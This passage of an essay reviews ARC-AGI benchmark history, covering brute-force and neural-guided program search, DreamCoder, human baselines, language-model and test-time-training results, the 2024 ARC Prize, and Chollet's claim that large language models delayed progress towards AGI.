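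Wind wrote that he did not feel his solution "brings us closer to AGI" (quoted in *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, 2023). A later analysis by ARC's organisers supports his view. It found that 49% of the private tasks were solved by at least one 2020 entry, mostly through brute-force search. An ARC-AGI-1 score below about 50% is therefore weak evidence of general intelligence, and a forecaster should not have treated a rise from 20% to 40% as progress towards AGI without knowing how the system achieved it.

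### Why brute force runs out

Wind had good reason to stop at four steps, because 142 operations can form about 407 million four-step sequences and about eight trillion six-step ones.

A language with 100 operations has 100^6, or 10^12, possible six-step programs. A computer that tests a million programs a second would take about eleven and a half days to try them all on a single puzzle. If a neural network ranks the operations at each step and the search keeps only the best five, there are 5^6, or 15,625, programs left, which the same computer could test in about a sixtieth of a second.

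Trying only the network's top five operations at each step shrinks the search, but the search fails if the right operation is missing from the five at any step. If the network ranks the right operation in its top five 90% of the time, and the steps are independent, all six steps succeed only 53% of the time. A guide that tries unlikely programs later instead of discarding them avoids this problem.

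Researchers had used such guides before ARC existed. In *DeepCoder*, Balog (2016) trained a network to predict properties of a program from its inputs and outputs, and used the predictions to direct an ordinary search. Microsoft Research's *Neural-Guided Deductive Search* scores each branch of a search by how well its best program is likely to generalize. On real text-editing tasks, it was 67% faster than the same kind of search without a network, and up to twelve times faster on some. These speedups are useful but far smaller than the 64-million-fold saving in the idealised example.

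### DreamCoder

Shortening the programs can also reduce the computation a search needs. Suppose ten new operations each bundle three old ones. The language grows from 100 operations to 110, but some six-step programs shrink to two steps, and there are only 12,100 two-step programs. Library learning means finding such bundles automatically.

Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, combined library learning with a neural guide. Their system repeats a cycle of three phases.

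In the wake phase, DreamCoder runs a neural-guided search on each task in a batch and keeps up to five programs that work.

The abstraction phase looks for code that the successful programs share. Two programs may use the same idea but have no code in common, so DreamCoder rewrites each one in a great many equivalent forms. For example, if one program doubles every number in a list and another subtracts one from every number, rewritten versions of both contain the general operation "do this to every item". DreamCoder adds such an operation to its library if this reduces the combined length of the library and the programs.

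The dreaming phase trains the network. DreamCoder typically has only 100 to 200 real tasks, which is too few for training, so it makes more. It assembles random programs from the library and runs them on inputs from real tasks to produce new problems. It then searches for solutions and trains the network to predict them. Half of the training uses these invented problems, and the other half uses solutions from the wake phase. As the library improves, the invented problems become richer, which improves the network and helps the next wake phase solve more tasks.

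Building a library of learned functions let DreamCoder find a program that sorts a list. In the starting language, that program would take 32 function calls, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that brute force would need more than 10^72 years to find it. DreamCoder first learned to filter a list, then used that to find the largest number, then the *n*th largest. With these functions in the library, sorting took five calls, and DreamCoder found the program in under ten minutes. On a set of text-editing problems, with ten minutes for each, DreamCoder solved 3.7% before learning and 79.6% after it.

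DreamCoder did much worse on ARC. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee gave it their PeARL language and an hour of processor time per task. It tested 3.1 billion programs and solved 70 of the 400 training tasks and 18 of the 400 evaluation tasks. Wind's program solved 209 of the training tasks and 160 of the evaluation tasks. In a separate test, the neural guide nearly doubled the number of training tasks solved, but library learning added only a few. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee suggest that PeARL already contained so many high-level operations that there was little left to discover. Library learning may also be poorly suited to ARC because Chollet made every task different, so a routine that solves one may rarely help with another.

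The guide cut the number of programs the search tested before finding a solution by a factor of about ten. If the search has more than ten options at each step, a tenfold saving adds less than one step of depth. A guided search also cannot find a program that the DSL cannot express. *Towards Efficient Neurally-Guided Program Induction for ARC-AGI* (2024) assumes that the DSL has every operation the test tasks need, which nobody can guarantee for hidden tasks.

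DreamCoder is relevant to the claim that AGI needs deep learning combined with program search, because it combined them in 2020. It worked well in several narrow fields but scored lower than a hand-written brute-force search on ARC, the benchmark Chollet had designed to measure progress. Combining the two methods was therefore not enough. Anyone who predicts that AGI will arrive late because such a combination is lacking needs to explain what DreamCoder was missing and how long that will take to supply.

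### How well people do

At first, Chollet had little evidence that people could solve ARC. He reported that at least one of three people with high IQs had solved each task. Two people also tried the private tasks and scored 97% and 98%.

Larger studies used ordinary adults recruited online. *Fast and flexible* (Johnson, Vong and colleagues, 2021) gave 95 people ten tasks each, drawn from 40 training tasks. *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) covered all 800 public tasks with 1,729 people, who usually did five each. Moskvichev and colleagues wrote an easier set, ConceptARC, with ten tasks for each of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside", and tested 415 people on it. All three studies allowed three attempts, and the table compares their results with those of Wind's program on the same tasks.

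| Tasks | People | Human average | Wind's program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 training tasks | 95 | 84% | 58% |
| All 400 training tasks | 783 | 76% | 52% |
| All 400 public evaluation tasks | 946 | 64% | 40% |
| 160 ConceptARC tasks | 415 | 91% | 52% |

People outscored Wind's program by 24 to 26 percentage points on the public tasks and by 39 on ConceptARC, which was created after he wrote the program. The larger gap fits Chollet's argument that a developer's knowledge can be mistaken for a machine's ability. But Moskvichev and colleagues excluded inattentive participants, which would have raised the human score on ConceptARC.

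The human averages are uncertain. About a quarter of the people in the evaluation-set study left before finishing, and LeGris and colleagues put the true average between 56% and 69%. People in the 2021 and 2024 studies also learned after each attempt whether it was correct, while a program submits its three answers together. On the first attempt, people averaged 48% on the evaluation tasks.

These figures conflict with the common claim that humans score 100% on ARC-AGI-1, which appears in a table by Vahdati and colleagues. LeGris and colleagues found that 790 of the 800 tasks were each solved by at least one person, and only about ten to twelve people tried each task. "Human level" on this benchmark can therefore mean 64%, 98% or 100%, and a forecast that uses the phrase should give the number.

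### Language models without long reasoning

The simplest way to test a language model on ARC is to write the grids as rows of digits, one digit per colour, and ask for the missing output. Models did very badly at this for years. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, according to Chollet, quoted in Willison (2024).

Bober-Irizar and Banerjee got a similar result for GPT-4, whose first answer was right on 15 of the 400 public evaluation tasks (just under 4%). LeGris and colleagues report that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, solved 21% of a sample of 150 evaluation tasks in two attempts. They also report 42% for a system that had GPT-4o write thousands of programs per task.

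Chollet and his colleagues interpreted the low scores as evidence that the models lacked fluid intelligence. Developers had scaled up their models by a factor of more than 10,000 between 2020 and early 2024, which greatly improved scores on tests that reward knowledge. If scale also produced the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, ARC scores should have risen much more. Under this interpretation, the models were applying stored patterns and failed when a task required a new one.

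Even then, there was some evidence that larger models solved more tasks. Among Meta's LLaMA models, the smallest solved 13 training tasks and the largest, about ten times bigger, solved 37. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee thought that still larger models might continue to improve.

The scores from GPT-3 to GPT-4o were a poor basis for a forecast. OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% in December 2024, but at the earlier rate of five points per 10,000-fold increase in scale, reaching the human average of 64% would have taken about twelve more such increases, which in practice means never. The low scores were evidence that one way of building and using language models was failing, but they were no guide to how soon someone would find another.

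### Whether the models could read the grids

Another explanation for the low scores is that the models could not perceive the puzzles properly. A person sees a red square at a glance, but a language model gets a long string of digits, in which two cells that touch vertically in a ten-column grid are about ten places apart. In Bober-Irizar and Banerjee's tests of GPT-4, the software that divides text into units could also merge neighbouring digits into one unit covering several cells.

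This might explain why GPT-4 had matched or beaten people on several other kinds of analogy puzzle but scored only 25% on ConceptARC in *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023). One of its lowest scores was 3%, on tasks about extracting objects from a grid. People scored 86% on those tasks and Wind's program scored 43%, but Wind had written object detection into the program. Moskvichev and colleagues acknowledge that people bring a highly evolved visual system to these tasks and that GPT-4 had nothing similar.

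Changing how the grids are presented helps. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee also gave GPT-4 rotated and transposed versions of each task, so that columns became rows, and allowed three guesses instead of one. It solved 32 evaluation tasks, up from 15, though some of the gain may come from the extra guesses. *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (2025) describes a method that transforms a task in several ways, gets an answer to each version, reverses the transformations and takes a vote. The method raised a specially trained model's accuracy on the private tasks 2.6-fold and helped its makers win a 2023 ARC competition.

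But a shallow grasp of the rules would also explain these gains, since someone who understands a rule can apply it to a grid turned on its side. GPT-4 still solved only 8% of the evaluation tasks, compared with 64% for people, so this remedy closed little of the gap. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) argues more generally that accuracy alone is a poor guide to the underlying ability.

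The perception objection has force under Chollet's rules, which call for shared priors. A model that cannot pick objects out of a string of digits lacks one of those priors, so its score reflects both the missing prior and any weakness in learning ability. One reply is that finding a better representation is part of intelligence, and that a person given the same digits could colour them in on squared paper. This is fair for a person with paper and time, but these models had to answer at once and could not redraw the digits.

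The two explanations lead to different forecasts for AGI. If the models mainly lacked a way to see the grids, developers could fix that with better encodings or training on images, and the low scores gave little reason to expect AGI later. If the models couldn't work out a new rule, better encodings would have helped only a little, and the delay to AGI would depend on how soon somebody found a method that gave models this ability.

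## The 2024 case for joining deep learning to program synthesis

In 2024, Chollet explained why he expected bigger language models to keep failing at ARC, and what he would build instead. He made the case in a June interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, and again in his keynote at the AGI-24 conference, *It's Not About Scale, It's About Abstraction* (Chollet, 2024). The fullest written version is *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis* (Knoop and Chollet, 2024), which ARC Prize published on 28 October. Mike Knoop co-founded the software company Zapier before launching ARC Prize with Chollet.

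The argument has five premises.

1. A language model stores a great many small programs, and it responds to a prompt by retrieving one or blending several.
2. A novel task needs a program that isn't in the store, so a system has to assemble it on the spot.
3. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors, is a poor way to find such a program from a few examples.
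4. Discrete search can find an exact program from a few examples, but the number of candidates explodes.
5. A trained network can supply intuition about where to look, which makes the search affordable.

Chollet concluded that general intelligence requires merging the two methods, with program search as the outer structure and deep learning inside it.

### Retrieval and novelty

Chollet calls the stored programs in premise 1 vector programs because each is a pattern of numbers inside the network rather than lines of code. Each program turns one kind of input into one kind of output. In a 2023 passage that Willison quotes, Chollet compares a prompt to a search query in a database of millions of such programs. The database is continuous, so a small change in the prompt leads to a similar program.

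His favourite example was the Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. He reported that language models could handle shifts of three or five, which are common in examples online, but failed at an unusual shift such as nine. A model with a general method for the cipher would handle every shift equally well.

Chollet stated a weak form of this premise in June, when he agreed with Patel that language models generalize to some degree, because a model with limited capacity has to build its programs from shared pieces. He stated a strong form in October, when he said that language models could not adapt to even the slightest novelty. The weak form is easier to defend, but accepting it means granting that the models can recombine what they know, which is a small amount of the ability that premise 2 requires.

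Patel offered the counterexample of Google's Gemini 1.5, which had learned to translate a language with fewer than 200 speakers from a grammar book and a dictionary in its prompt. Chollet replied that the model had probably found the necessary templates in its vast training data. One could dismiss almost any success this way, since nobody can list everything a model has learned.

When Patel suggested that the middle layers of a language model might already be searching for programs, Chollet answered that this was possible, but that such a model should then be able to solve ARC. The solution to an ARC task is a short, simple Python program, so even a modest ability to invent programs should raise the model's score.

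### Why he wanted both methods

Premises 3 and 4 describe opposite weaknesses. Gradient descent uses computation efficiently because every error indicates which way to adjust the weights. But it produces a fitted curve, which Chollet considered reliable only close to the training data, so it needs a great many examples. Program search can find a general rule from one or two examples, but a failed program gives little information about what to try next, so the search soon requires too much computation.

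Chollet proposed a system that would search for programs using two neural networks, one to suggest the next step and another to judge whether a half-built program was worth continuing. He compared this to chess, where a strong player picks out a few promising moves from experience and calculates only the lines that follow from them.

He also described a second way to combine the methods, in which neural networks serve as parts of the program. For example, a network could turn a raw grid into a list of objects, so the search would work with objects instead of cells.

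### Two kinds of abstraction

The five premises rest on a theory of abstraction. For Chollet, abstraction means comparing several things, keeping what they share and dropping the details that don't matter. He thinks there are exactly two ways to do it.

*Value-centric abstraction* measures how close things are on a continuous scale and merges the close ones into a prototype. People recognise a badly written 7 this way, because the mark is nearer to other 7s than to any 1. Chollet associates this kind of abstraction with perception and intuition.

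*Program-centric abstraction* means finding exact matches between structures. For example, a procedure that adds up the prices on a receipt follows the same steps as one that adds up the lengths of the songs in a playlist, so a programmer would replace both with one routine that totals any list. An approximate match is not enough, because a routine with one wrong step gives wrong answers. DreamCoder's abstraction phase did this kind of abstraction when it searched for code that its successful programs shared.

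Chollet thinks all cognition mixes value-centric and program-centric abstraction. He said transformers, the network design behind language models, were capable of the first but poorly suited to the second. His example was that they could not reliably add numbers, even after training on most of the internet.

Chollet used the idea of a map to show how the two kinds could work together. Finding a route through the Paris metro is a discrete problem with many possible paths, but a glance at a map shows roughly which direction to take. He suggested training a network to place ARC grids on a similar map. A line from the input grid to the output grid would pass near other grids, which might be the intermediate steps of the solution. Another network could map the programs themselves, so that a search could start in a promising area. Chollet said that people had only begun to explore these research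 proposals.

The distinction is useful, but it doesn't show that a machine needs two separate mechanisms. Patel pointed out that the brain does all its work with connected neurons, and Chollet agreed, calling the difference a matter of degree. If one kind of hardware can learn both kinds of abstraction, a large enough neural network might too. Several research groups ran experiments that year that could help settle whether it would in practice.

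### Thousands of programs per puzzle

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, began working on ARC a few days before the June interview, after a colleague insisted that language models could do better on it. In *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, Greenblatt (2024) describes six days of work on a system that used OpenAI's GPT-4o without retraining it.

The system gave GPT-4o each puzzle as images and as several kinds of text, including lists of the cells in each connected shape. The prompt also contained worked examples of careful reasoning. GPT-4o reasoned about the rule and wrote a Python program for it, about 5,000 times per puzzle. The system ran every program on the demonstration pairs, took the 12 most promising failures, and gave GPT-4o the output of each. GPT-4o wrote about 3,000 corrected versions. The system then chose the answer by a vote among the programs that fitted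 all the pairs.

Greenblatt tested the system on 100 public evaluation tasks, allowing three guesses for each.

| Version | Programs per task | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Simplest prompt | 1,024 | 25% |
| Best prompt | 1,024 | 30% |
| Best prompt | 2,048 | 34% |
| All prompts together | 5,120 | 37% |
| All prompts, plus revision | about 8,000 | 50% |

With two guesses, the final score was 48%. The sample was small, so the true figure could easily be five points higher or lower. A version that wrote 2,048 programs per task later scored 43% on ARC Prize's leaderboard for commercial models, which uses the semi-private tasks. That score makes it unlikely that GPT-4o was mainly recalling published answers.

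Greenblatt estimated that without revision, the best prompt would have needed about 100,000 programs to reach 50%, roughly twelve times as many as he used. Writing more programs gave diminishing returns, with each doubling adding about three percentage points. Knoop and Chollet calculated that beating the benchmark this way would take more than 100 million programs per task. They argued that a person who sees two or three possible rules and checks them works much more efficiently.

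Greenblatt instead argued that GPT-4o's use of the demonstration pairs was a weak but real form of learning, contrary to the claim that a frozen model learns nothing from its prompt. Picking the best of several thousand programs works only if the right one is fairly likely to be among them. In a language of 100 operations, 5,000 random guesses would have about a one in 200 million chance of hitting a particular six-step program, and Python allows far more possibilities. GPT-4o must therefore have used the pairs to get close to the answer before any programs were checked.

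Some of the remaining failures had little to do with reasoning. GPT-4o could not read the colours from images of grids larger than 12×12, and it often made small coding errors, such as off-by-one errors. Greenblatt estimated a 60% chance that a next-generation model with much better vision, using the same method, would beat typical online workers.

### Who could claim the result

Chollet saw the result as support for his view. In a reply that a commenter quoted under Greenblatt's post, he wrote that generating many programs, checking each by running it and keeping those that work *is* program synthesis. The method combines the language model's intuition with the exactness of the Python interpreter.

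Greenblatt answered that if adding a Python interpreter makes a system a hybrid, then the claim that hybrids are necessary is not very interesting. Human software engineers are also much worse at their jobs without a computer to run their code. The commenter replied that the claim could still be false, because a language model might one day solve ARC by writing the answer grids directly.

The commenter's reply holds only if Chollet would count such a model as evidence against him. In June, he had discussed a very similar system, a small language model that Jack Cole's team trained on generated puzzles and then briefly trained again on each test puzzle. It predicted the answer grid without writing a program and scored about 35% on the private tasks. Chollet described its method as "effectively a form of program synthesis", reasoning that the extra training assembled building blocks already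 in the network into a pattern that fitted the puzzle. On that definition, almost any system that adapts to a puzzle confirms his view, so the view no longer distinguishes his approach from its rivals.

### Training on the test puzzle

The method that Cole's team used is now called test-time training. Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, worked out which parts of it matter. Their main system used Llama 3, an openly available language model with eight billion weights, which they had first trained on a large supply of artificial ARC-like puzzles. For each test puzzle, the system went through these steps:

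1. Hide the output of one demonstration pair and treat that pair as a miniature test, with the other pairs as its examples. A puzzle with three pairs gives three miniature puzzles.
2. Multiply these by rotating, mirroring and recolouring the grids and by shuffling the order of the examples, up to a limit of 250.
3. Train a small add-on to the network, called an adapter, on the miniature puzzles. The main weights stay as they were.
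4. Predict an answer for several orientations of the real test grid, submit the two that win a vote, and start the next puzzle with a new adapter.

This took about seven minutes per puzzle on one high-end graphics processor. On all 400 public evaluation tasks, the score rose from 18.3% to 47.1%.

In trials on 80 tasks with a smaller model, the full method solved 29. It solved 16 fewer without the rotations and other transformations, 11 fewer when the network trained on single pairs instead of miniature puzzles, and 7 fewer when all the puzzles shared one adapter instead of each having its own. The last result fits Chollet's description quite well, since each separate adapter acts as a temporary program for one puzzle.

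These results challenge premise 3, because gradient descent found usable rules from a handful of examples. But it had a lot of help from the artificial puzzles, which gave the network extensive practice, and from the transformations, which supplied the human knowledge that rotating an ARC grid usually preserves its rule. Chollet objected to this sort of practice in June, pointing out that a five-year-old can do well without having seen any similar test.

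The method also worked outside ARC, but unevenly. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 varied reasoning tests, Akyürek and colleagues skipped the artificial practice and still raised average accuracy from 50.5% to 57.8%. However, accuracy fell from 85.7% to 80.4% on one test, which involves working out whether logical expressions are true or false. They suggest that test-time training helps with patterns more than with step-by-step calculation. One test is weak evidence, but the result fits Chollet's view that gradient descent suits one kind of abstraction better than the other.

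### Writing the rule or predicting the answer

Greenblatt's system worked by *induction*, which means finding an explicit rule and running it. Test-time training, as Akyürek and colleagues used it, is a form of *transduction*, which means predicting the answer directly from the examples. Comparing the two systems would not show which approach is better, because they used different models and training data.

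Li, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, removed those differences. They wrote 100 Python programs by hand. Each program solved one ARC training task and could generate new input grids for it. They used language models to recombine these programs into 100,000 new puzzles with known solutions. They then trained two copies of the same eight-billion-parameter model on these puzzles, one to write the program and the other to fill in the output grid.

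On the public evaluation tasks, the program-writing model (induction) solved 11% and the grid-predicting model (transduction) solved 13.5%. Together they solved 19.5%, so there was little overlap in the tasks they solved. When the researchers retrained the models from different random starting points, each method still tended to do better on the same tasks. Induction did better at counting and at combining several ideas, while transduction did better at perceptual judgements, such as whether a shape is more horizontal than vertical.

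This experiment is the best evidence from 2024 for Chollet's two kinds of abstraction, because both models had the same network design and training puzzles. But both were transformers, including the one that wrote exact programs, so the experiment supports the idea that there are two ways of working, not the idea that neural networks are suited to only one of them. Li and colleagues also note that, in theory, the two models should converge with unlimited training data.

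A larger version used 400,000 puzzles, test-time training for the grid predictor and up to 20,000 programs per task. Induction on its own solved 38% of the tasks and transduction 43%. The combined system tried induction first and fell back on transduction if no program fitted the examples. It solved 56.75%, compared with an average of 60.2% for people. The models beat people on the hardest fifth of the tasks but did worse on the easiest fifth.

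Better test-time training later reduced the gap between the methods. Li and colleagues' original grid predictor could solve 42.2% of the tasks that their program writer solved. That figure rose to 73.5% after Akyürek and colleagues applied their own version of test-time training to the predictor. The improved predictor scored 53.0% alone and 61.9% with the program writer, so explicit programs still helped, but only by 8.9 points.

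Li and colleagues doubted that either a cleverer program search or more training data for the predictors would be enough. They proposed a programming language whose basic operations are neural networks, an idea that closely resembles Chollet's second way of combining the methods. They called building it at scale an open problem.

### The ARC Prize 2024 results

ARC Prize ran its first contest from June to November 2024 and offered $500,000 to the first team to reach 85% on the private tasks. Entries had to run on limited hardware, and winners had to publish their solutions. No team reached the target, but the best score on the private tasks rose from 33% to 55.5% during the year. According to ARC Prize, the top prize-winning team, the ARChitects, scored 53.5%, and the next two scored 40%. Li and colleagues won the best paper award, and Akyürek and colleagues came second.

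The hardware limit constrained program search. Li and colleagues had to cut their system to a few hundred programs per task and drop test-time training. It scored 19% on the private tasks, while the grid predictor alone scored 18% and the program writer alone scored 4%.

A second leaderboard allowed commercial models and much more computation. ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that Jeremy Berman, a software entrepreneur, came first with a refinement loop. It had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write Python programs, tested them on the examples, and used the best as starting points for new variations. It also kept some less successful but different programs so that the search would not settle too early on a wrong idea. The Cornell and MIT teams behind the two prize-winning papers submitted a joint entry.

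| System | Method | Score on semi-private tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone | Direct answer | 14% |
| Greenblatt | 2,048 programs per task | 43% |
| MIT and Cornell | Test-time training and program writing | 47.5% |
| Berman | Up to 500 programs per task, revised in cycles | 53.6% |

The joint entry scored 61.9% on the public tasks, about 14 points more than on the semi-private ones. Akyürek and colleagues suggest that the semi-private tasks differ more from their training data, and acknowledge that Llama might have been trained on the public tasks.

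None of the scores was far above the 49% that the 2020 entries had reached collectively, so even the best systems of 2024 may have solved few tasks that simple search could not solve.

### How the premises fared

The 2024 results supported premise 2, that a new task needs a new program, most strongly. Every high-scoring system did substantial work specific to each puzzle, by writing code or adjusting weights. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score nearly quadrupled when Berman gave it a way to test and revise its solutions.

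That improvement also counts against the strong form of premise 1. Berman did not change the model's weights, so the model already had whatever let it write the right program. Chollet had told Patel that true reasoning consists of building a new program from "bits and pieces of existing programs". By that definition the model was doing some reasoning, though unreliably, even if it was only recombining familiar pieces.

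Premise 3 was the weakest. Chollet could defend it by arguing that test-time training needs too much practice on similar puzzles, which is a reasonable objection about efficiency. But the premise is hard to reconcile with calling test-time training a form of program synthesis, because gradient descent would then be one way to synthesise a program.

Guided search, the subject of premises 4 and 5, clearly worked. Berman's system wrote at most 500 programs per task, while Wind's 2020 program stored millions of intermediate results. But both leading program-writing systems used ordinary commercial language models as guides, not the specially trained maps that Chollet had proposed. Better language models make better guides, so people who expect scaling to produce AGI could also cite these results as evidence for their view.

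The experiments did not establish that explicit program search is necessary. A system that never wrote a program came within nine points of the best combined score on the public tasks. Both methods were also still improving, so the ranking at the end of 2024 was not a reliable guide to which would eventually perform better.

Chollet said in October that AGI was still a very long way off. Greenblatt thought it plausible that, with suitable tools, AI could greatly accelerate research and development once effective training compute had grown another 100-fold to ten-billion-fold. At tenfold growth a year, that would take two to ten years from 2024.

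The disagreement depends partly on which invention Chollet thought was missing. Greenblatt had built it in six days if program search broadly includes a language model that writes and runs code. On a stricter reading, Chollet meant a system that learns its own building blocks and searches deeply with few wasted attempts, which nobody had built by the end of 2024.

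## Did large language models delay general intelligence?

Chollet thought the invention was still missing partly because the field had stopped looking for it. In the June 2024 interview, he told Patel that "OpenAI basically set back progress towards AGI by quite a few years", probably five to ten. His reasons were that OpenAI had led the top laboratories to stop publishing their research, and that language models had "sucked the oxygen out of the room" by taking resources that could have gone to other ideas. He thought progress had been faster in 2015 and 2016, when perhaps a thousandth as many people worked on AI, because they explored more directions.

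Chollet and Knoop launched ARC Prize the same day. According to The Decoder's *$1 million ARC Prize aims to refocus researchers on general AI research*, they wanted to steer the field back towards AGI. The contest addressed both complaints by paying people to try new ideas and requiring winners to publish. It also gave them a reason to state the problem strongly.

### Closed laboratories

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the number of weights (175 billion), the dimensions of the network, the mix of training text and the amount of computation. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, the company withheld all of these, citing competition and safety. Knoop complained in the interview that Google's paper on Gemini had no technical detail either. He thought the companies were betting that a single laboratory would make the breakthroughs, even though open sharing had produced the transformer.

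Google researchers published the transformer in 2017. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its rules on publication. Its sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) reports that the rules included a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and that one researcher could not imagine the company releasing the transformer papers now. It also mentions investors' concern that Google had lost its early lead to companies such as OpenAI. This gives some support to Chollet, who blames OpenAI for its rivals' decisions to publish less.

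A six-month publication embargo delays an idea by only six months. A delay of years would require companies to never publish some important papers, and nobody outside the companies can count those.

The rest of the field has become more open. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, examined 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences. The share of empirical papers that provided both code and data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. They estimate that the number of reproducible papers published each year grew from about 305 to 7,265, but this relies on an earlier study that tried to reproduce only 22 papers. The survey also covers only published papers, so it can't show whether laboratories are withholding their few most valuable results even as the average paper becomes more open.

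Companies still publish some AI research. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) finds that industry funded less than 2% of AI papers in 2015 and more than 11% in 2020, and that the share has since fallen by 14%, to about 9.5%. This decline is small, but the count includes minor papers as well as important ones.

The method for training reasoning models stayed secret for about four months. OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained it. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, with its weights and a paper describing the training, which rewarded answers that a computer could check. DeepSeek also described two methods that had failed, one of them a tree search like those used in programs that play Go. Chollet had wanted negative results like these, having complained that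 the big laboratories tried ARC, did badly and published nothing.

DeepSeek had to repeat some of OpenAI's work, but it knew from o1 that there was something to find. Secrecy therefore probably delays progress by months when a product reveals that an idea works. The delay is unknown for ideas that a laboratory tried and shelved, because outsiders get no such hint about them.

### Research topics, people and money

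If language models diverted the field, research topics should have narrowed faster once the models became popular. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for this change in 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. They measured the distance between pairs of papers on a scale from 0, for identical use of words, to 1, for no words in common. In computer science, the average distance fell at a nearly constant rate from 2015, slowing slightly after 2021. It did not fall more sharply after GPT-3 in 2020 or ChatGPT in late 2022.

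Bekkerman and colleagues attribute the decline to researchers concentrating on deep learning and, later, generative AI. An earlier study, *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020), came out too soon to reflect GPT-3. It found that the variety of topics in AI had grown as deep learning spread, then levelled off and perhaps begun to shrink. It also found that company laboratories worked on a narrower range of techniques than other institutions.

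Chollet's memory of a more varied field in the mid-2010s therefore looks accurate. But the timing suggests that deep learning in general, rather than large language models, narrowed the field. Google promoted deep learning at least as much as OpenAI did, and Chollet helped by writing Keras, a popular software library that made deep learning easier to use.

The number of papers on an approach can also grow while its share of all papers shrinks. The five conferences that Coakley and colleagues studied published 1,206 papers in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024. If the share on unfashionable approaches had fallen from 10% to 2%, the number of such papers would still have doubled, from about 120 to about 240. Language models caused a delay only if fewer people worked on the missing idea than would have without them, and these studies don't show that.

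Counts of papers are poor evidence of where the best-paid people and most of the computing power went. There is less evidence on this, but it favours Chollet more. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) cites a finding that 70% of new PhD graduates in the field go straight into industry. OpenAI dropped video generation to concentrate on its core language models, according to Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*. PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team* reports that within about a year Google reassigned most of the researchers who wrote the papers on AlphaFold, its Nobel-winning system for predicting protein structures. Their reassignment doesn't necessarily mean that they now work on language models.

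Some insiders agree with Chollet. Jerry Tworek, who worked on o1, left OpenAI because he believed the industry was stuck in a local optimum, according to Stellar Moments' *Jerry Tworek* (2026). A local optimum is a position that no small change can improve, even though a better one exists further away. *Francois Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI* cites a March 2025 survey of 475 AI experts, in which 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Companies still invested heavily in scaling, but they had products to sell. An expert can also doubt that scaling is enough to produce AGI without thinking that it delayed it.

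### LeCun's and Sutton's complaints

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, also called language models an off-ramp on the way to human-level AI. In 2024, he advised students who wanted to build the next generation of AI to leave language models to the big companies. He expects progress to come from networks that learn how the world behaves, for example by watching video and predicting what happens next.

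Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued in a September 2025 interview that language models imitate what people say, have no real goals and do not learn from the consequences of their actions. He wants agents that keep learning from their own experience.

LeCun and Sutton agree with Chollet that the field concentrated too heavily on language models, but they disagree with him about what it neglected. LeCun's networks would still learn by gradient descent, which Chollet considers the source of language models' limitations, and Sutton's plan gives program search no special role. If Chollet is right about what is missing, moving billions of dollars from language models to LeCun's research might not have brought AGI any closer. Reinforcement learning, Sutton's own field, also gained from the language model boom because reasoning models depend on it.

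### What language models gave back

Chollet told Patel in the same interview that a high-scoring ARC solver would probably need to use some aspects of language models. He considered the memory they provide the easy part of building intelligence, but his proposed program search also needs a good guide, and the best guides of 2024 were commercial language models. DreamCoder's builders had to train their own guide. Companies that wanted to sell chatbots later paid for a far better one, which no program-synthesis group could have afforded.

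The boom has also funded people who want to try other approaches. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, has raised $3 billion for his company Safe Superintelligence. In *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he describes 2012 to 2020 as an age of research, 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling, and the years from 2026 as another age of research. His five years of scaling match the lower end of Chollet's estimate, but scaling produced results in that period, so the match doesn't show that five years were lost.

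Language models then passed the test on which Chollet had based his case. In June 2024, he was "pretty skeptical" that one would score 80% on ARC within a year. Six months later, OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% using a very large amount of compute. In the statement that Willison quotes, Chollet said o3 could adapt to novel tasks, an ability earlier GPT models had never shown. Later models did well at the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI built o3 from a language model, though Chollet can reply that it was no longer a plain one.

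AI systems now also contribute to research. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) mentions an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. Anthropic has introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. *OpenAI chief scientist thinks 'perplexity' might be the key* (Kahn, 2026) describes alarm in the industry over a report that AI is speeding up AI research.

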